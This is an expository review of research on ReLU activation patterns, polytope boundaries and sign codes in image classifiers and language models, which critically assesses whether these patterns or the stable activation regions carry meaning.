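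Srivastava and colleagues also drew their t-SNE maps for untrained networks, and the result fits the random picture well. The first hidden layer showed some structure, but the last showed none. Two images of the same digit often share many bright pixels, so the angle between them tends to be small, and random boundaries preserve that similarity. Further random layers make the angles between inputs more alike (two inputs at right angles are only about 71 degrees apart after a wide random ReLU layer), which probably explains why the structure had faded by the last hidden layer. Training produced the ten clean clumps in the trained network's last hidden layer, but it may have done so by moving images of the same digit into similar directions, without arranging the boundaries in any special way.

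The same fact explains why examples can still be grouped by meaning after their activations are turned into bits. Black and colleagues found this mildly surprising, since the bits discard the magnitudes. Their explanation was that a pattern confines the activations to a small region, so much of the information about magnitude survives. That may be partly true, but the clustering doesn't depend on it. If every boundary passed through the origin, the polytopes would be cones, and a pattern would contain no information about a vector's overall length. The bits would still record its direction, and inputs with similar meanings would still cluster as long as their activations pointed in similar directions.

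Reducing activations to patterns loses some information. Srivastava and colleagues compared nearest neighbours based on real-valued activations with those based on patterns, for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. These networks used maxout, which passes on only the largest value from each small group of neurons. The pattern here records which neuron in each group had the largest value.

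| Error rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 9.9% | 34.5% |
| Nearest neighbours on activations | 9.6% | 37.5% |
| Nearest neighbours on pre-activations | 10.1% | 41.4% |
| Nearest neighbours on patterns | 11.4% | 43.6% |

The paper reports that using patterns instead of pre-activations leads to a drop of 1.25 and 2.26 percentage points. Compared with the activations that the next layer receives, the drop is 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.1 on CIFAR-100. Patterns gave slightly worse neighbours than activation vectors on both datasets, whereas we would expect better neighbours if patterns captured meaning better.

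A proper control for GPT-2 Small would keep the trained model's inputs to an MLP and replace only the boundaries. One could take the 768 numbers that enter the MLP for each token, draw 3,072 random hyperplanes through the origin, and cluster the resulting patterns with the same settings. An untrained network would not work as this control because both its inputs and its boundaries are random. People who did not know where each cluster came from could then judge which ones had a single meaning, perhaps by trying to spot an example slipped in from another cluster. If the random boundaries did as well as the trained ones, the clusters would be evidence only about directions.

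More recent work on image classifiers leaves this question open. In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a nearest-neighbour classifier that compares the signs of the last hidden layer matches the full network's accuracy once the network is deep and wide enough, even with smooth activation functions. One would expect this improvement with width if the signs work by recording angles, since more neurons give a more precise measurement of an angle. They tested small images with class labels and left language models to future work.

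## How much of a network's output depends on the pattern alone

A network's activation pattern could predict its answer without helping to produce it. Both depend on the same input and weights, so a classifier given only the pattern may succeed because the pattern contains information about something else, such as the angles between activation vectors. To find out whether the pattern affects the output, researchers have to change the pattern while keeping the rest of the activations fixed, or change the rest while keeping the pattern fixed.

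The pattern can't determine the output exactly. Throughout wedge 11 of the two-neuron network, the output is x₁ + 3x₂ − 2, which can be any number. But a classifier's answer depends only on which class has the highest score, so the pattern might determine the answer without determining the scores.

### Signs and magnitudes

Göring and colleagues write each activation h as a product:

h = S × M

The sign S is +1 if h is positive and −1 otherwise, and the magnitude M is the absolute value of h. The split works best for activation functions whose output has the same sign as the pre-activation. These include ReLU, GELU, SiLU (the sigmoid gated linear unit described earlier) and tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. For a pre-activation of −1, the four functions output 0, −0.16, −0.27 and −0.76. Göring and colleagues count zero as negative, so the sign is −1 in all four cases, but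 the magnitudes are very different. They call the signs of all the neurons together the sign code, which is the activation pattern with −1 in place of 0.

### Gates with their own weights

The idea of separating a neuron's gate from its linear part is older. A ReLU neuron uses the same weights to determine whether it is on and to compute its output. *Decoupling Gating from Linearity* (Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) gives each neuron two sets of weights, u for the gate and w for the linear part. The neuron outputs w · x if u · x is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. With u = (1, −1) and w = (0, 3), the input (2, 1) opens the gate and the output is 3. The input (1, 2) closes the gate and the output is 0.

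Gradient-based training can't adjust u, because a small change in u almost never changes the output. Fiat and colleagues therefore drew the gates at random and trained only w, so the polytopes stay fixed and training changes only the map inside each one. With one hidden layer and fixed gates, the output is a linear function of the trainable weights, so minimising squared error is ordinary linear regression. Fiat and colleagues proved that about m/d neurons, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough to memorise m random examples with d inputs each. The best result they cite for ReLU networks requires about m²/d. For 10,000 examples with 100 inputs, that is roughly 100 neurons with fixed gates and a million with ReLU.

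They also proved that the best network with random gates can compete with the best ReLU network whose weights stay close to their starting values. They did not claim that the two are equivalent in general. On some problems, using the same weights to set a neuron's gate and to compute the value it passes on leads training to a better solution. Their analysis also covers only networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

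The patterns in these networks are not learned. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, asked whether the same is true after ordinary training. They took the gates of one network and used them in a second network of the same shape, whose weights they trained from a random start. The second network did worse on new images than a standard kernel method that corresponds to an infinitely wide network when the gates came from early in the first network's training. It beat the kernel method and did as well as a normally trained ReLU network when the gates came from late in training. From experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they concluded that a ReLU network stores almost all the information it learns in its gates.

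That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Good gates made it possible to relearn good weights, but the relearning used the training labels again. Magnitudes also mattered in both networks. The first network needed them to compute its gates layer by layer, and the second passed them on wherever a gate was open.

Their theory also suggests a different way to compare patterns. When the gates are fixed and the network is very wide, the similarity that governs learning is the dot product of the two inputs multiplied by the number of paths that are on for both. In a fully connected network, the number of shared paths from each input coordinate is the product, over all layers, of the number of neurons on for both inputs. Three layers with 50 shared neurons each give 125,000 shared paths, while 25 per layer give 15,625. Hamming distance, by contrast, treats a neuron that is off for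 both inputs as just as much of a match as one that is on for both.

### Classifying images by their signs

The nearest-neighbour experiment by Göring and colleagues is the broadest test so far of what can be predicted from signs. They trained 540 image classifiers, one for each combination of three architectures, four activation functions, three datasets, five training-set sizes and three random starts. The architectures were a plain feedforward network, ResNet-18, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Classifying images by their nearest neighbours on last-layer signs can match the full network's accuracy. With 15 neighbours voting, the two accuracies stayed close across all the architectures, activation functions and datasets.

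To see when this happens, they varied depth and width in further networks and measured the sign gap, the absolute difference between the two error rates. The gap was large in shallow or narrow networks and fell below three percentage points once both depth and width were large enough. Even in big networks, the gap can depend on depth. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, a network with ten layers of 1,024 neurons was 83.0% accurate, and voting among its sign neighbours was 82.3% to 82.6% accurate, depending on how many voted. With eight layers of the same width, the network was 82.6% accurate and the vote was 77.0% to 78.0% accurate.

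The sign gap compares overall error rates, so it can be zero even when the two methods give different answers. For example, each method could be wrong about a different fifth of the images.

Neural collapse, in which the activations of each class shrink into a tight bunch around their average, doesn't explain the result. If the activations had collapsed, almost any summary of them would separate the classes. But Göring and colleagues found that in feedforward networks, the spread within classes was still larger than the spread between them in most cases. A classifier that picked the nearest class average reached at most 60% to 70% accuracy, compared with about 80% for the networks themselves. The angle between activation vectors might still explain the result.

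### Splitting a class score in two

Göring and colleagues also derived a condition under which the signs determine the network's answer. The score for class c is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations plus a bias:

f_c = Σⱼ w_cⱼ Sⱼ Mⱼ + b_c

For each neuron j, let μⱼ(+1) be its average magnitude over the inputs that give it a positive sign, and μⱼ(−1) its average over the rest. Adding and subtracting these averages gives

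f_c = [Σⱼ w_cⱼ Sⱼ μⱼ(Sⱼ) + b_c] + Σⱼ w_cⱼ Sⱼ (Mⱼ − μⱼ(Sⱼ))

The part in square brackets depends on the input only through the signs. The remaining sum, the residual, contains everything that the actual magnitudes add. The equation would be exact with any reference values, but the average is the best guess at a magnitude, in squared error, when only the sign is known.

In the two-neuron network, where y = 2h₁ − h₂, the residual can change an answer. If h₁ averages 1.5 and h₂ averages 0.8 when each is on, the sign-only score for pattern 11 is 2 × 1.5 − 0.8 = 2.2.

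| Input | Activations (h₁, h₂) | Sign-only score | Residual | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.2 | −1.7 | 0.5 |

Under the earlier rule that a score above 1 means "cat", the signs alone give "cat" for both inputs. The full network gives "cat" only for (2, 1). For (1, 0.5), the sign-only score exceeds the threshold by 1.2, but the residual is larger than that. With several classes, the same reasoning applies to the margin, which is the difference between two classes' scores. The signs can pick a different class from the full network only if the margin's residual is at least as large as the sign-only margin.

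Width helps because the two parts grow at different rates. Suppose each of d neurons contributes m to the sign-only margin on average. The total is d × m. The residual is a sum of d deviations, which are as likely to be too high as too low, so many of them cancel. If they are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of σ, the whole residual has a standard deviation of √d × σ. The ratio between the two is therefore

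Z = √d × m/σ

With m = 0.1 and σ = 1, a layer of 25 neurons has a sign-only margin of 2.5 and a typical residual of 5, so the magnitudes often decide. A layer of 2,500 neurons has a margin of 250 and a typical residual of 50. (The abstract of the paper gives √d as the growth rate of the sign-only part itself, but in the derivation that part grows with d, and the ratio grows with √d.)

A standard inequality then limits how often the residual can make the full network's prediction differ from the one based on the signs alone. For C classes, the share of inputs where this happens is at most C − 1 times the average of 1/Z², where Z is the lowest ratio against any competing class. With ten classes and a Z of 10 for every input, the limit is 9%. With a Z of 3, it is 100%, so the inequality guarantees nothing.

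The measurements fit this account only partly. In six-layer feedforward networks with SiLU, Z was about 4 at a width of 64 and about 9 at a width of 4,096. If m and σ had stayed the same, this 64-fold increase in width would have multiplied Z by eight, but Z only slightly more than doubled. Width alone was also not enough to make Z large. With one hidden layer, Z stayed below 0.23 even at a width of 4,096, because the average contribution m was close to zero. The deviations are also not always uncorrelated. Their average absolute correlation was at most 0.10 up to a width of 256, but reached about 0.6 in some wider networks. Göring and colleagues attribute this to neurons that are almost always on or almost always off, which leave fewer neurons to vary.

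Even where the split works well, it gives little support to polytope groups as units of interpretation. The sign-only score is a weighted sum with one fixed contribution per neuron and sign, so switching a last-layer neuron on changes the score by the same amount whichever other neurons are on, much as adding a direction does. If each combination of neurons had a separate meaning, the effect of one neuron would depend on the others.

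### Flipping signs and randomising magnitudes

To test whether signs cause the output, Göring and colleagues altered activations in trained networks in two ways. In one test, they reversed the signs of randomly chosen neurons' activations in every hidden layer and let the later layers compute on the result. In the other, they replaced the magnitudes with random numbers unrelated to the image, while forcing every neuron to keep the sign it had in an undisturbed run.

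| Network | 20% of signs flipped | All magnitudes random, signs enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward with ReLU, on SVHN | Near chance (10%) | Loses about 36 points |
| Feedforward with GELU, on SVHN | Near chance | Loses about 34 points |
| Feedforward with SiLU, on SVHN | Near chance | Loses about 32 points |
| Feedforward with tanh, on SVHN | Near chance | Loses about 2 points |
| ResNet-18, all four functions, on CIFAR-10 | Near chance | Keeps 93–95% accuracy |

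The two tests are not equally severe, so the large contrast between their results, especially for the ResNets, may overstate the importance of the signs. The damage from flipped signs grows with each layer, while the damage from random magnitudes can't spread in this way because the correct signs are restored at every layer. Göring and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They enforced the signs because disturbed magnitudes would otherwise have changed the signs of later neurons, corrupting both parts at once.

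Magnitudes in one layer help determine the signs in the next. In the three-neuron network, the inputs (0, 1.4) and (1, 2) both switch h₁ on and h₂ off, so their first-layer signs are identical. But h₁ is 0.4 for one and 2 for the other, and only the larger value switches on the second-layer neuron g. The magnitude test shows that the full set of signs is enough to recover the class, at least in some networks, but not that a network could have produced those signs without its magnitudes.

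Randomising every magnitude in a feedforward network tests only whether the output layer can determine the class from the last hidden layer's signs. The last hidden layer then contains its stored signs multiplied by random numbers, whatever happened in the layers before it, so randomising the whole network has exactly the same effect as randomising that layer alone. The same is true of a ResNet if the test includes the output of its last block. Göring and colleagues attribute the ResNets' robustness to their skip connections, which add each block's input to its output. Another contributor is probably that ResNet-18 averages each channel over the whole image before the output layer, which cancels some of the random variation.

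Within a single layer, flipping 20% of the signs moves the activation vector about as far as replacing all the magnitudes, assuming the activations follow a bell curve centred on zero. Flipping the signs leaves a cosine similarity of about 0.6 between the old and new vectors, an angle of 53 degrees. Replacing every magnitude with a random one from the same curve leaves a similarity of about 0.64, or 50 degrees. Much of the difference in the table may therefore come from letting one kind of error accumulate while correcting the other. A fairer comparison would disturb one layer by the same angle with each method, then let the rest of the network run without further intervention.

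The test has a further problem in ReLU networks. Reversing the sign of a neuron that outputs 2 makes it output −2, a value that no ReLU ever produces. Reversing a neuron that is off does nothing, because its output is zero. So the test never switches a neuron on or off, and it gives the next layer negative inputs that never occurred in training. To test the activation pattern itself, one would set neurons that are on to zero and give neurons that are off a typical positive value.

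The magnitude test has a similar defect. Taken literally, the formula S × M gives an off neuron a random negative output instead of zero. GELU and SiLU neurons with negative signs normally have outputs closer to zero than those with positive signs, and random magnitudes remove that difference too. This fits the order of the losses in the table, since tanh is the only one of the four functions that treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically.

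The theory does not cover the most impressive results. For tanh networks, Z stays around 0.5 at every width tested, which is far too low for the theory to guarantee anything, even though random magnitudes barely reduce these networks' performance. Z can also be low in ResNets. Göring and colleagues say that the interventions are the stronger evidence in both cases.

### Pushing same-class patterns apart

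A network could rely on its signs and still use a different, unrelated pattern for every training image. To test whether shared patterns matter for new images, Göring and colleagues added a training penalty on overlap between the patterns of each pair of images from the same class. They measured overlap using a smooth version of each neuron's on-off state across all hidden layers. For ReLU, GELU and SiLU, the penalty counted only neurons that were on for both images. Two patterns that match in exactly half their positions, as unrelated patterns would, can still have a quarter of their neurons on in both.

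The experiments used feedforward networks with eight layers of 1,024 neurons, trained on SVHN. A SiLU network trained with the penalty reached 97% training accuracy but only about 40% test accuracy, compared with a little over 80% for a similar network without the penalty. With the penalty, only about a third of the five training images whose patterns were nearest to a given image's pattern belonged to the same class as that image. ReLU and GELU networks behaved similarly, and tanh networks were less affected. Halving the strength of the penalty gave the same result. In a wider set of ordinary networks, those in which neighbouring patterns more often belonged to the same class also tended to do better on new images, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

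The experiment shows that networks can give correct answers for nearly all their training images even when images of the same class share few active neurons. Shared patterns therefore aren't necessary for producing an output, but they seem to accompany the ability to generalise to new images.

It is less clear whether the patterns themselves are responsible. Penalising shared active neurons also pushes the activation vectors apart, so the experiment would have much the same result if generalisation depended instead on the vectors having similar directions. Göring and colleagues concede that the penalty may affect correlated properties, but they still call the result causal evidence. A useful control would use a different penalty to push same-class vectors apart by the same angle and compare the loss in accuracy.

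All of this evidence comes from small image classifiers trained on MNIST, CIFAR and SVHN. Göring and colleagues leave large-scale models, language models and regression to future work. Regression should be harder to do from signs alone, because the exact value of the output matters, not just which score is highest.

### When patterns settle during training

If patterns hold most of what a network learns, we might expect them to settle before the weights do. *Regime Change Hypothesis* (Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is at least possible by showing that, for almost every choice of weights and almost every input, a small enough change to the weights leaves the input's pattern unchanged.

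They then tracked 18 combinations of model and dataset. After each training batch, they measured the average change in the weights and the share of neurons that had switched on or off for a fixed sample of validation inputs. They smoothed both curves, rescaled them to run roughly from 0 to 1, and averaged each over the whole run. A low average means most of the change happened early or in short bursts. For GPT-2, with its GELUs replaced by ReLUs, the average was 0.97 for the weights and 0.08 for the patterns, a ratio of 12.

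| Model | Dataset | Ratio of weight change to pattern change |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | MNIST | 0.71 |
| ResNet34 | CIFAR-100 | 1.12 |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-100 | 3.6 |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-100 | 11 |
| GPT-2 | WikiText | 12 |

The average ratio was 3.85, but a few transformers raise the average, and the median is about 2.7. Five of the 18 ratios lie between 1.05 and 1.3. The ratio compares relative amounts of change, as Pérez-Corral and colleagues caution. It doesn't measure time, although they summarise the result elsewhere by saying that pattern changes decay three times earlier.

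The training algorithm may explain some of the highest ratios. All seven transformers used AdamW, which rescales each weight's steps so that their size depends mainly on the learning rate. The experiments did not reduce the learning rate during training, so weight changes would stay large even if the network had nearly stopped improving. The transformer measurements also covered only the ReLU layers, not attention.

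Even when few neurons switch at a time, the changes to the patterns can add up. If 0.01% of neurons switch after each batch and none switch back, 10% will have switched after a thousand batches. In Lakshminarayanan and Singh's experiment, gates from early in training generalised much worse than gates from the end, which suggests that these later changes matter.

### How many bits the pattern carries

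Patterns and magnitudes can also be compared by estimating how much information each gives about an image's class. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* does this for networks with three layers of 5 or 7 neurons, trained on MNIST with each image reduced to ten numbers. Identifying the digit takes 3.32 bits. The first layer's pattern gave about 0.95 bits, and the combined pattern of all three layers gave about 2.0. Adding layers can't lower the estimate, because the longer pattern includes the shorter one, so only the size of the increase is informative.

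An estimate based on the activation vectors gave 2.7 to 2.8 bits in every layer. This is about 1.8 bits more than the pattern provides in the first layer and about 0.65 bits more in the third. Part of the difference may be error, since the method used for the vectors tends to overestimate. But the magnitudes in these narrow networks probably contain a good deal of information about the digit that the pattern lacks. This agrees with the large sign gaps that Göring and colleagues found in narrow networks.

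The pattern can also reveal more than the vector. A ReLU network may send inputs from different polytopes to the same activation vector in a later layer. If those polytopes contain different classes, someone who knows the whole pattern can tell the inputs apart, but someone who knows only the vector can't. The paper expresses the balance as

information in the vector − information in the pattern = information the vector adds within polytopes − information lost when polytopes overlap

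On a synthetic dataset with seven classes of points in the plane, the estimate for the pattern had overtaken the estimate for the vector by the fifth layer.

Such estimates are uninformative when nearly every image has its own pattern, as would happen with layers of 1,024 neurons. The method therefore can't measure how much the magnitudes add in the wide networks where signs alone predict the class best.

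## Whether polytope boundaries fall where meaning changes

If groups of polytopes are units of meaning, boundaries should be denser between groups than inside them. Black and colleagues' second prediction was that boundaries are denser between inputs with different features than between inputs with similar ones. The finding that inputs with similar activation patterns share a class does not test this, because randomly placed boundaries would produce the same result. Testing it requires measuring where training puts the boundaries.

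### Why boundaries might separate meanings

Black and colleagues gave two reasons for their prediction. The first is that a network with features in superposition needs thresholds to stop one feature from setting off another's detector, and the natural place for a threshold is between the features' directions. In the example with fur at twelve o'clock, wheels at four and leaves at eight, each detector turns on or off at a line perpendicular to its arrow, so the three boundary lines run through the odd hours. A vector can turn up to 30 degrees either way from the fur arrow without crossing a boundary, but it crosses two on the way from fur to wheels. Random lines through the origin would be as likely to run along the fur arrow as beside it.

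The other reason is that networks fold their data. Suppose one class lies at x = −1 and x = 1 and another at x = 0. No single threshold separates them, even after an affine map. But ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) maps the first class to 1 and the second to 0, so a threshold of ½ separates them. Both neurons switch at x = 0, exactly where the second class lies. The sum ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(−x − ½) also makes the classes separable, but its neurons switch between them, at −½ and ½. Folding is therefore a good reason to expect boundaries near the data, but a weaker reason to expect them between classes.

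### The density test in InceptionV1

Black and colleagues compared pairs of photographs in InceptionV1. Photographs of different things tend to produce activation vectors that are far apart, and a longer line between two vectors crosses more boundaries, wherever the boundaries lie. The researchers therefore used boundary density, the Hamming distance between two patterns divided by the Euclidean distance between the two vectors. If two vectors are 50 units apart and their patterns differ in 2,000 positions, the density is 40 per unit.

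In the trained network, the average density was lower for pairs from the same class than for pairs from different classes (Welch's t-test, t(1873.3) = −14.7, p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶). In an untrained network, density was not lower for pairs from the same class.

The p-value is tiny, but Black and colleagues called the difference small, and their chart starts its vertical axis at 80% to make it visible. The p-value may also be too low, because the test assumes that the pairs are independent, and the same photographs probably appear in many pairs.

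The gap was larger in layers closer to the output. Black and colleagues had expected this because two photographs of dogs share the fur, faces and tails that later layers represent, but may not share the lines and curves that early layers represent.

A small gap in density could arise even if the boundaries were random. For random boundaries through the origin, the expected Hamming distance between two vectors is proportional to the angle between them. The Euclidean distance between vectors of equal length grows more slowly than the angle, because it is measured along a straight line rather than around the arc. Density, the ratio of the two distances, is therefore about 6% higher at 90 degrees than at 60. Photographs from different classes are usually further apart in angle, so random boundaries would also produce some difference in density. The untrained network may not be a good control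 for this. In another experiment, Black and colleagues noticed that different inputs to their untrained network converged on the same output, so the angles in its later layers may have been tiny for every pair.

### How depth crowds boundaries together

Depth can also make boundaries dense between classes, as this function shows:

g(x) = 2 ReLU(x − ¼) − 2 ReLU(x − ¾)

The network's output g(x) stays at 0 until x reaches ¼, rises with a slope of 2, and stays at 1 from ¾ onwards. If a second copy of the network takes g(x) as its input, its neurons switch where g(x) is ¼ or ¾, which is at x = ⅜ and x = ⅝. The neurons of a third copy switch at x = 7/16 and x = 9/16. Five copies in sequence have ten boundaries, eight of them within ⅛ of x = ½. The final output is almost a step, rising from 0 to 1 over a stretch only 1/32 wide.

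If inputs below ½ are cats and those above are dogs, the boundaries are densest exactly where the class changes. Every copy has the same two boundaries, half a unit apart in that copy's own input. The later copies' boundaries are closer together when measured in the network's input, because the earlier copies have stretched the space between cats and dogs.

Black and colleagues measure distances at one layer but count switches in all the layers from there to the output. Their result could therefore mean that training moved boundaries to the gaps between classes, or only that it stretched those gaps, pulling the classes apart. The prediction is correct either way, but if stretching is the cause, the network's derivative would show the same gaps without any need to count switches.

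### Boundaries near training data

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) had already measured boundary density in smaller networks in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST and counted the neurons that switched along three kinds of ellipse through the input space. The first kind passed through three training images of different digits, the second through three images of the same digit, and the third through random points. Density was uniform along the random ellipses. Along the other two kinds, it dropped sharply near the training images, and between those images it was higher when the digits differed.

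This matches Black and colleagues' prediction, but it has another explanation. A blend of two 3s may still look like a 3, but a blend of a 3 and a 7 usually doesn't look like any digit. Novak and colleagues therefore suggested that the path between different digits passes through less realistic images. On this account, boundaries are dense where the network had no training data, whether or not meaning changes there.

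They also found that, across 2,160 networks that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, the size of the derivative of a network's class probabilities near test images correlated with how well the network did on new images. The number of boundaries generally did not correlate with it, because that number depends heavily on how many neurons a network has.

Black and colleagues adapted a method from this work to draw slices of InceptionV1. One slice was the plane through the vectors for photographs of a banana, a coffee cup and a projector, in the 40,768-dimensional space of inputs to inception5a. To make a heat map, they laid a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 points over a plane like this, computed each point's activation pattern from inception5a to the output, and measured the Hamming distance between the patterns of neighbouring points. After some blurring, the map showed that polytope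 boundaries were densest in the region separating the three photographs.

This picture is weak evidence. Black and colleagues wrote that the network has too many boundaries for such maps to show class differences directly. The middle of the triangle is also closer to the origin than the corners are. If the three corner vectors have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other, the middle is only 58% as far from the origin. The scaling test described below found that boundaries are dense at about that distance in every direction, so the dense middle may have little to do with the difference between bananas and coffee cups.

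Spherical interpolation avoids this problem by gradually rotating one vector toward another instead of following a straight line between them. Black and colleagues tried it in inception3a, estimating the density at each step from 150 random points nearby. Density was highest in the middle of the path, where the predicted class changed several times, but they called the trend relatively weak. When they averaged 200 interpolations for each layer, density rose about halfway along the path in early layers, while in later layers it decreased and the curve flattened. This is hard to reconcile with the pairwise test, in which later layers gave the clearest results.

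### Scaling and the shell of boundaries

The third prediction was that scaling an activation vector changes the predicted class where the vector crosses a region dense in boundaries. Black and colleagues measured the boundary density around scaled vectors in InceptionV1 and found a peak about halfway between the original vector and the origin. They describe this peak as a "shell" of closely packed boundaries around the origin. It appeared in every direction they tried, even for random noise, but not in an untrained network. As they scaled a vector up, the density fell, but the predicted class still changed many times.

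In the two-neuron network, (1, 0.5) and (2, 1) lie on the same ray and in the same polytope, but only (2, 1) counts as a "cat", so the class changes without crossing a boundary. The same can happen in any ReLU network. A ray from the origin crosses only a finite number of boundaries, so the density of boundaries along it must eventually fall to zero. But the class scores inside the last polytope can keep growing at different rates and overtake one another. Black and colleagues gave a related explanation, that a large vector can move a long way even if the map applied to it hardly changes.

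They called the prediction only partly supported because the shell seems to mark just the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning. Nothing marked the outer limit, where the meaning changes from cougar to cheetah.

Even the inner limit is doubtful. The peak also appears for random noise, so it can't depend on what the vector represents. The untrained network may lack the peak because biases often start at zero, and without biases, scaling a vector switches no neurons. This would be a simpler explanation than the network having learned the peak. Black and colleagues were not sure what causes the shell. They suspected that it is related to most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lying near its surface, but this is equally true before training.

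### Stable regions in language models

Later work on language models started from the output. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for places where a small change in activations suddenly changes what the model computes. They took two prompts, A and B, and recorded the residual stream after the first layer at the last token. They then ran the model on prompt A but replaced this vector with

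A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α between 0 and 1. At each step they measured how far the final layer's output had moved from its normal value for prompt A.

Janiak and colleagues gradually moved a model's activations from their values for one prompt to their values for another. When the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, and then stayed near its value for the second prompt. When the prompts were a sentence ending in "a cloud of mist" and the same sentence ending in "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a steady rate. They concluded that the model divides its activations into stable regions, and that the second pair probably lies within one region.

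Janiak and colleagues repeated the measurement on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in two OLMo models and three Qwen2 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps in the output were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training. Before training, the output changed at a nearly constant rate. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, and did not explain the exception.

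It is less clear that the regions correspond to meanings. In Qwen2-0.5B, the pairs of prompts with the smoothest change consistently ended in the same token, and those with the sharpest jumps ended in different ones. Two prompts that both end in "the" may have nothing else in common. The vector after the first layer probably still depends mainly on the token itself, so many of these regions may separate words rather than meanings. The pair with "mist" and "dust" suggests that meaning also matters, but it is one of only three similar pairs, which Janiak and colleagues chose by hand.

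### Why the regions seem larger than polytopes

Janiak and colleagues argued that stable regions are much larger than polytopes. In Qwen2-0.5B, many neurons have a gate, a number that controls how much of the neuron's signal gets through. The researchers counted the gates in the last layer whose sign differed between prompt A and prompt B. Typically hundreds or thousands differed, although the path between the prompts seemed to cross the edge of a stable region only once.

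An appendix calls this direct evidence, but the discussion calls it indirect because nobody had estimated the size or number of the regions. "Indirect" seems right for two other reasons. The gates are smooth, so a change of sign is not a true polytope boundary. More importantly, comparing the two ends of the path doesn't show where the gates switched. If a thousand gates switched during the jump and none on the flat stretches, each region might contain very few of these boundaries. Showing that a region contains many polytopes requires counting the switches on the flat stretches.

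Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, came close to doing this in GPT-2 Large. They also interpolated between prompts that differ only in the last token, and called the flat stretches plateaus. At each step they recorded which neurons in each MLP had a positive output, then divided the number of switches since the previous step by the distance that the MLP's own input had moved.

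The density jumped at the edge of the plateau in nearly all layers. A comparison pair without a plateau had no such jump. Shinkle and Heimersheim connected this to earlier findings by Humayun and colleagues that boundaries in image classifiers are concentrated along the borders between classes.

Shinkle and Heimersheim measured distance at each MLP's own input, so stretching by earlier layers can't explain their result. Measured this way, the chain of copies of g would have the same two boundaries in every copy, on either side of the midpoint, with no extra density at the jump itself. The result is therefore better evidence for the second prediction than the InceptionV1 test is. But the published plots show example pairs rather than an average over many. Shinkle and Heimersheim also call the rise in boundary density "medium-sized", which suggests that neurons also switch on or off along the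 plateaus, where the output barely changes.

Their other experiments indicate that the MLPs produce the plateaus. Holding the MLPs' outputs constant along the path removed the plateaus, while doing the same to the attention layers had little effect. The derivative of the MLPs also peaked at the jump. Each successive layer made the plateaus flatter and the jump sharper, much as each copy of g did. A version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm gave almost identical curves.

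### Directions and the edges of plateaus

If the edges of plateaus matter, their shape might reveal what functions as a unit in the network. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations towards one direction, towards another, and towards mixtures of the two. They measured how far each rotation had to go before activations in the later layers changed by a set amount.

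Let u and v be the distances moved along the two directions, each divided by the distance that breaks the plateau when moving along that direction alone. They modelled the edge of the plateau as

uᵖ + vᵖ = 1

If p = 2, the edge is a circle in these units, and a mixture breaks the plateau at the same distance as a pure direction. If p is larger, the edge bulges outwards between the two directions, so a mixture has to go further to break the plateau. As p grows without limit, the edge approaches a square, and each direction has its own threshold, independent of the other.

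| Directions tested in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions optimised to change later layers (MELBO) | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between random prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Directions of greatest variance | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
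| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

Directions likely to represent features have values above 2, while the controls have values close to 2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found the same for the matched-prompt directions in five other models. Gemma-2-9B belongs to the model family that was the exception in 2024, but they rotated activations instead of moving them in a straight line, so the two results need not conflict.

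The effect is modest. With p = 2.4, an equal mixture must go about 6% further than a pure direction, compared with 41% if the thresholds were fully independent. The true values of p may be higher, because the candidate directions are probably imperfect. In a toy model with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also caution that plateaus might reflect general robustness rather than a mechanism for removing interference.

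*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations built by adding up sparse autoencoder directions lack the plateaus that surround real activations. So a list of active directions and their strengths is not enough to describe a stable region, at least for the directions that such autoencoders find.

### Regions that affect behaviour

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped such regions without counting neurons. They moved activations of Llama, OLMo and Qwen models around a circle centred on the origin and measured how fast the output of a few later layers changed. A "basin" is a region where the output changes slowly because the layers squeeze nearby activations together. A peak in speed between two activations means they are in separate basins.

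Pairs of real activations usually had such a peak between them. Pairs of artificial activations with the same average and correlations between entries mostly shared a basin. The height of the peak distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUC between 0.94 and 0.996, depending on the model. Llama had separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek text along the directions between the languages, and the English basin was the largest.

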